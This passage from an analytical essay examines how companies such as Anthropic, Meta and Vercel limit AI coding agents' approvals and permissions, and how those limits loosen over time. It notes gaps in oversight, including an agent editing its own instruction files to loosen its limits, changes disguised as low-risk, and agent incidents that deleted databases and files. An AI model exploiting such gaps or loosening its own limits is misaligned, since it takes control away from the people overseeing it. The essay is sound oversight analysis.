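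Anthropic's version is more flexible and easier to get wrong. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, a set of three agents: one looks for bugs in pull requests, another handles failed tests and comments, and the third, Claude Approvals, can approve changes where the team's policy allows it. When Anthropic launched the bug-finding agent in March, agents did not approve pull requests, according to Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests*.

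A team writes its policy in a file that lists paths and how many people must approve changes to each. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* suggests two people for billing code and one for test data, once an automated review has passed. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest wins. A team can also run the policy in a mode that reports its decisions without enforcing them, much like Vercel's first phase.

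The same guide warns of several ways that a change can merge without anyone else having looked at it:

- The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that asks for one person may add no reviewer.
- If a rule asks for nobody, a change that a program wrote can merge without any human having seen it.
- Claude can approve a change that no person or agent has reviewed, unless the policy requires an automated review first.
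- The policy blocks nothing until the team also makes it a required check on GitHub.

These settings are easy to misread. Someone who saw "one person required" would probably assume that it meant someone other than the author.

Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, objects that the starter policy doesn't protect the files that steer a team's agents. This gap is serious because an agent could use those files to loosen its own limits. According to Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, though, Anthropic's command for preparing a pull request in the same product won't commit changes to such files, so a person has to do it. A team should require approval from at least one person other than the author for changes to the policy file and any file of agent instructions.

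Mawer also argues that a classifier should be able to add reviewers but not remove them. Under that rule, a mistaken "low risk" label would do no harm, because the usual reviewer would still check the change. But the team would save no reviewing time, and saving time is the main reason to use a classifier. The rule suits code where a single mistake could do serious damage, but Vercel's results suggest that it is too strict for page layouts and documentation.

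### How the Claude Code team reviews its own code

The team that builds Claude Code has AI do most of the reading in code review. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change, according to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Several agents then search for bugs, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review covers security. An unresolved finding blocks the merge.

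A classifier determines whether each change needs zero, one or two human approvals, though changes to some paths always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to merge with no more than one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks reverts and incidents to check that the time saved on review isn't lost to repairs.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Those are good results, but the models and the review process also changed, and Wang doesn't separate the effect of using fewer human reviewers from the effects of those changes. The total number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

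One criticism of this process is that every non-human reviewer is Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) reports that a second model reviewed 51 changes Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These figures come from one developer's own logs, and a fresh review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. But the result fits the concern that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. A company can test this cheaply by running a model from another AI developer on a sample of merged changes.

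Engineers who review less code also learn less about it. Anthropic says nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). This isn't alarming in itself, since few people know all of any large program. Adams and colleagues looked at the trade-off between faster review and shared knowledge at Meta. They consider it favourable for now because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this could change as automation spreads.

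OpenAI also describes a way to automate approval while keeping people on risky changes, according to InfoQ.

### Who controls the release

Approving a merge also approves a release unless the organization separates the two decisions. At Vercel, a merge appears to start a deployment, since the company traces each rollback to the pull request that triggered it. An agent that approves a merge there is in effect approving a release.

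Anthropic usually releases new Claude Code features in stages, starting behind a feature flag with only its employees using them. A version then goes to users who have chosen the latest releases, and later to those on the slower, stable channel. According to Wang, the change's author and the on-call engineer watch for problems and can switch off a flag or revert a broken version. Meta also typically deploys new code to a small part of the system first, and engineers monitor it and roll it back if necessary.

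In both companies, people mostly supervise the release as it happens. This can work better than reading the code beforehand, because a live system may reveal faults that nobody would see in the code.

A staged release protects users much less when a change alters shared data. In the database repair, the new search code could go to 1% of customers first, but dropping a column from the customer table affects all of them at once, even if the company releases the accompanying code gradually. Dropping the column therefore needs its own approval, even at a company with an excellent release process.

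Feature flags can also let code reach users without human review. Vercel counts code behind a switched-off flag as low-risk, which is reasonable because users can't reach it. But one agent may write that code, another may approve it, and an engineer may later turn on the flag without reading the code. A company that relies on flags should therefore decide who may turn one on, and give that person the record of who or what has reviewed the code.

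### Which changes still go to a person

The published rules differ in detail, but they can be compared on what needs a second person.

| Organization | What can merge without a second person | What needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Changes from qualified authors and sources that pass every RADAR check | Open-source code, code under Sarbanes-Oxley, and anything that fails a check |
| Vercel | Low-risk changes, such as styling, documentation and tests | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure, reserved paths, very large changes and unfamiliar authors |
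| Claude Code team | Changes in the classifier's lower tiers | Certain paths, and changes that the classifier considers riskier |
| PyTorch | Low-risk changes by maintainers who could already approve changes to those files | Changes by everyone else |
| Small teams whose agents never merge | Nothing that an agent wrote | Every change by an agent |

Every organization in the table keeps people involved in the changes it considers riskiest, but each decides for itself what counts as risky. Vercel, for example, treats tests as low-risk, while Meta bars any runbook with the word "test" in its name from merging automatically, to keep a person involved in changes to its testing systems. Adding a test rarely breaks anything, but Meta's caution seems wise for edits to existing tests, because automatic approval depends on tests to catch mistakes and a weakened test can let later ones through.

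Meta, Vercel and the Claude Code team also keep some code outside the classifier's control. This is sensible because a classifier will sometimes mislabel a dangerous change, whereas a rule that covers a whole folder applies to every change in it. These rules often cover code related to money. Meta excludes code that affects its financial reports, Vercel sends payment changes to a person, and Anthropic gives billing code as an example of code that needs two approvals. The reasons vary. A mistake in payments can hurt customers, while compliance rules would require some of Meta's controls even if its agents made no mistakes.

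Unfamiliar contributors usually get a human reviewer too. Vercel never automatically approves their changes, and PyTorch limits automatic approval to people it already trusts. An unfamiliar contributor could be an attacker who knows that a model approves low-risk changes and so has a reason to disguise a harmful change as low-risk.

These rules all apply to pull requests. In the database repair, they would cover the rewritten search code, but an agent with the right credentials could drop a column, replace the database key or email every customer without opening a pull request. Even if a company requires two people to approve every merge, nobody may be checking those actions unless it also limits the agent's credentials or sends them through the same review.

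## How the limits loosen as agents improve

Tool makers and organizations keep changing these limits, mostly to let agents do more. Amazon's extra friction for critical deployments is one of the few recent changes in the other direction. Some loosening makes sense, since a limit that suited last year's agents may waste people's time today. But limits also loosen when nobody has checked whether the agents have become reliable enough.

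Suppose an engineer has to approve every index that an agent adds to a live database, and after a few quiet months the approval disappears. The team has earned this relaxation if it meets four conditions:

- It gathered evidence about this class of action, not just about the agent in general.
- A named person decided to drop the approval.
- The team has a stopping rule, meaning a result that would bring the approval back.
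- It can reverse the change, which requires engineers who still know how to check an index.

Loosening a limit without these is drift, as when a busy engineer clicks "don't ask again". The new limit may still turn out to be a good one by luck, and loosening a limit with these in place can still go wrong.

### Exceptions that users add

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

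Many of these rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. Both kinds of rule in effect remove the limit, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to all users or only to those with rules, so the share of all users who had removed the limit is somewhere between a quarter and a half.

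In addition, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once. A more informative figure is that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off, although some of those sessions may have run in sandboxes, where turning them off is reasonable.

People often grant exceptions like these more out of impatience than because of evidence. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. Participants in the study by Salerno and colleagues also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when pressed for time. A user can delete such a rule later, but only if they remember it exists. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what an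 agent can do.

A tool can make narrower exceptions easier to grant. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that stores the boundaries of each permission and prompts the user again only when an action falls outside them. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred the new system.

Developers who give agents more autonomy don't seem to compensate with closer review or more safeguards. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval habits for seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and the use of safeguards showed a significant link.

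The same survey suggests that how much autonomy developers grant agents depends more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2.1%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but the activity would probably have mattered more if developers set limits mainly by risk.

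### Approving more and interrupting more

Experienced Claude Code users give it full automatic approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, according to an early-2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

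Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That may well be sensible for editing code, but interrupting can't fully replace approval. PocketOS's agent deleted a database in nine seconds, before anyone could have stopped it. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or stuck (17%). The comparison may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool, since people who distrust it may give up long before their 750th session.

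People seem to loosen limits even when the agent hasn't changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches of work without human intervention grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, with no jump at each model release, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic's other possible explanations include growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

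Complex tasks got less human oversight than simple ones. On Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies build on its models, 87% of tool calls in simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks.

### Reviewers who become more lenient

A limit can loosen without anyone changing a setting if the people who review agents' work become less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months in 2025. From the first half of their reviews to the second, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which they requested changes halved. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers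 weren't becoming more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers become habituated, inspecting less after a series of good experiences. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Reviewers who had rationally learned to trust agents, they argue, would approve more but inspect just as closely.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because even a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better. The study didn't measure code quality, and developers updated the agents during the period. However, the rise tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence that better agents don't explain all of it. A project could check its own reviews by having a second person review a random sample of approved changes.

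### When the default moves

A tool maker can loosen limits for many users at once by changing a default. Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command unless the user chose otherwise, but auto mode became the default within months of its launch.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Auto mode appears as a research preview for Team customers, who have to turn it on |
| August 14 | It becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still have to choose it |
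| Late October | Anthropic starts making it the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the new mode in isolated environments. By August, Anthropic was calling it a suitable default for ordinary work but advising users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

Anthropic met some of the conditions for justifiably loosening a limit. It ran the experiment with paid testers and commissioned outside evaluations, which is far more evidence than most companies gather before changing a setting. Users can switch back, and administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone. But in its announcement, Anthropic didn't say who made the decision or what result would lead it to restore the old default. The evidence also covers dangerous actions in general, so it can't show that the change is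 justified for a specific kind, such as database commands. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer sessions.

The new default is stricter for some users, because it ignores the broadest allow-rules and checks actions that would have run freely with permission checks off. The software company Gusto adopted it partly because frequent prompts were pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. But an engineer who used to read every prompt carefully has lost a check.

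A tool maker may have good grounds for changing a default, but a customer can still adopt the change without deciding to. This happens when an update stops a company's agents from asking for permission and nobody there considers what those agents can access. Anthropic says it will email Enterprise administrators before the default changes for their organizations, which at least gives someone a chance to decide.

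### Meta's wider threshold

Adams and colleagues report that Meta relaxed RADAR's risk-score threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR's approval rate afterwards reached 60.31%.

Besides checking the record of its runbooks, Meta expanded the system gradually and could pause any source that caused incidents. It can also tighten the threshold again, since the threshold is a setting.

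The published evidence is weaker. Relaxing the threshold admitted changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the score ranks as riskier than those already admitted. To judge the decision, we would need the incident rate for the newly admitted changes, but Adams and colleagues give rates only for everything RADAR reviewed. A low rate among the safer changes could hide a higher rate among the new ones. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. Meta may have the missing figures, but another company can't use the published ones to justify the same step.

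One organization within Meta relaxed the score threshold for automated changes until it effectively excluded none, and relied on the AI reviewer instead.

### When advice becomes authority

People can give a tool more authority without it becoming more accurate. Adams and colleagues describe how Meta went from using risk scores to inform people, such as by alerting reviewers to a risky change, to using them to automate the decision. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approvals allows a similar shift.

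When a risk score is only advisory, a reviewer still reads a dangerous change that the score wrongly ranks as safe. If the score makes the decision instead, perhaps nobody reads that change, so the same mistake does more harm. Before giving a score that authority, a team should find out how often it ranks dangerous changes as safe.

### Normalization of deviance

In 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to launch the shuttle *Challenger* despite known problems with its seals. She called the process normalization of deviance, in which a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because it has repeatedly not led to disaster.

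*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the *Challenger* case. Engineers had openly documented erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable. The evening before the January 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then anyone urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

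The people who authorized the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues identify four things that sustain such beliefs: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, divisions that keep safety information from decision makers, and oversight that loses its independence. The first two could plausibly arise in a software team. After 300 deployments without incident, an engineer who wants to bring back the approvals has to explain why, and everyone can see how much time they would take.

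A long clean record does limit how high an agent's error rate is likely to be, so Barkett and colleagues overstate the case when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. But the space shuttle's record only looked clean because people had counted flights with damaged seals as successes. If an agent deletes the wrong table and a backup happens to save it, the team should still count an error.

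Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of judging each change separately. Its MCAS software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes, began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually widened the software's authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. A company that relaxes an agent's limits one by one should sometimes review them all together.

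These cases show how drift can lead to disaster, but not how often it does. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and nobody investigates the many relaxations that caused no trouble.

### Losing the skill to check

Loosening a limit becomes harder to reverse if people forget how to do the work. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes a controlled study in which developers who used AI help scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than developers who did the same tasks without it. Those who fully delegated the coding did worst. The test mainly measured failure to gain new skills rather than loss of existing ones. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Anthropic has expressed a similar worry that junior engineers who rely on AI from the start may never learn to check AI-written code.

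There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found only one study that tested this directly. It covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool. The doctors saw different patients in the two periods, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop.

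If software engineers do lose skill in this way, a drift toward more agent autonomy could come to look justified. Out-of-practice engineers would catch fewer errors, and a company that measured this would conclude that their approval adds little. Having engineers do a small random share of the agent's tasks themselves would help them stay in practice.

### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose an agent adds *n* indexes without a mistake. If its true error rate is ε and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The highest error rate that the record can't rule out, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

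(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, ε is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is about 0.3%. After ten clean runs, the exact formula gives 26%, so the agent could still be making a mistake in about one run in four.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this formula to calculate how many clean runs an agent needs before it may act unattended, which depends on what a mistake would cost. The table assumes a check that costs $10 and catches 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, and an agent that performs the action 20 times a month. It lists how many clean runs it would take to show that errors are too rare for the check to be worth its cost.

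| Loss from a wrong action | The check stops paying below | Clean runs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 error in 136 | About 400 | 20 months |
| $100,000 | 1 error in 1,360 | About 4,100 | 17 years |
| $1 million | 1 error in 13,600 | About 41,000 | 170 years |

A single error along the way would raise the last requirement to about 65,000 runs.

A tested backup can therefore do more to justify autonomy than years of good results. A backup that cuts the loss from $1 million to $10,000 also cuts the number of clean runs needed by a factor of 100.

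A team can also make some failures impossible. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion clean tests to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. It considers proving most of the program's behaviour correct and testing only the rest. Suppose a restricted credential rules out mistakes in 99% of an agent's tasks. The agent could then make mistakes in 1 in 136 of the remaining tasks and still average only 1 in 13,600 overall. About 400 clean runs, all from the remaining 1%, would be enough to show this.

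Even a low error rate makes failures likely over many actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that at an error rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would include five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

### What weakens a clean record

If a person approved every run, a clean record may show only that the reviewer was good. An agent that proposes dropping the wrong column once in 20 runs will have a clean record if the reviewer stops it every time, but it will cause damage once the reviewer leaves. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* raises this problem about its own method. Jarmak recommends recording every proposal, including those that people reject, change or leave to time out. If an engineer approves each database query only after correcting its target, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent isn't ready to work alone.

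A new model version also weakens the record, because the earlier runs came from a different system. Jarmak makes the same point about changes to the prompts or the harness. A record that takes 17 years to build is of little use because models change much faster than that. Auto mode launched with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and by July outside testers were evaluating it with three newer models.

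Discarding the old model's record entirely would be wasteful, since a newer model is often better. But the new model may make mistakes that the old one didn't. A team could run the new model on saved tasks, especially those that went wrong before, and require human approval for some actions again until it has its own record.

The environment can change even when the model stays the same. An agent might safely clear hundreds of test folders before it meets one with links to live files, as in the reported loss of 48,218 files. A good record on one action also doesn't carry over to another. Jarmak points out that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace credentials.

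Finally, the 3/*n* rule overstates the evidence when runs resemble one another. Suppose 1,000 clean changes consist of 100 nearly identical edits to each of ten tables. For predicting how the agent will handle an eleventh table, that record may be closer to ten runs than to 1,000, and the upper bound closer to 26% than to 0.3%. Copies of the same agent also share weaknesses, so one fault can affect many teams on the same day.

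### Whether some approvals should be permanent

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, written by more than 100 contributors from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society, favours letting agents earn autonomy. Its companion report on agents argues that people can't approve every action in a long task, so they should make decisions at points chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers can relax these approvals as agents prove reliable. The companion report also cites a good example of a stopping rule, an AWS framework in which agents automatically lose autonomy after a security event.

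This approach lets people loosen or tighten the limits as evidence comes in, but evidence about rare, serious mistakes may take longer to gather than they can wait.

For that reason, Jarmak argues for a permanent floor, a set of actions that always require human authorization, however well the agent has performed. It would include irreversible actions and those with a large blast radius, where a mistake could do more harm than the agent's record justifies risking. Most importantly, routine successes wouldn't count towards removing the floor.

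The statistical argument supports a long wait better than a permanent ban. A thousand companies with 41 clean runs each would together have 41,000, though differences between their systems would make the combined record weaker evidence. Tests on realistic copies of a database could add more evidence. Jarmak's advice on expanding autonomy also has little evidence behind it, as the book acknowledges: one practitioner's article and one controlled study.

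Another view is that a weak human check is itself unsafe. People who approve prompts without reading them catch few mistakes, but their company may still believe someone is watching. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has argued that requiring manual approval of every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety. Willison agrees that making people click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

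This is a strong objection to prompts for routine commands. It is weaker against a floor that covers only a few severe actions, because an engineer who reviews two planned deletions a month can investigate each one. The testers were clicking through a stream of prompts, so we can infer little about that engineer from their 13.6% figure. If careful reviewers also turn out to miss most mistakes, removing their approval wouldn't make the deletions safer. The company would do better to withhold the credential or build a way to recover the data.

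These positions are compatible for most everyday work, since none requires a person to approve every harmless command. They conflict over the few actions that could do severe damage, and which position is right depends largely on how well an attentive person can check those actions. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also seem to want more than a good record. More than half of their responses about what would make them grant more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

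### If agents never made mistakes

If an agent always did exactly what its user intended and no attacker could mislead it, only some of the reasons to involve other people would disappear.

Whether an action can be undone would matter much less. For example, the agent would tell the user that a column holds loyalty points, and would drop it only if the user still wanted to. A second person's approval would no longer be needed to guard against the agent's errors, though it could still guard against the user's bad judgement.

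Much of the reason for narrow credentials would disappear too. But a perfectly obedient agent with an administrator's key would give every user an administrator's power. If a company doesn't want a junior employee to read everyone's salary, it would still have to limit what the agent can do for that employee. Someone with the authority to grant access would have to set those limits.

External effects would remain a concern, because an agent that makes no mistakes can still do harm if its operator wants it to. If MJ Rathbun's operator had wanted to attack Shambaugh, a better agent would have written a more convincing attack. Outsiders would still need some control of their own, such as an open-source project's right to refuse contributions from agents.

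Limits based on accountability would loosen least. Even a flawless agent couldn't certify code for the Linux kernel or serve as the second person who guards against a dishonest colleague. A person wouldn't have to approve each command, however. If a company ended its loyalty scheme, the agent could drop the related database column unsupervised, but a person would still have to decide to end the scheme and answer to the customers who lose their points.
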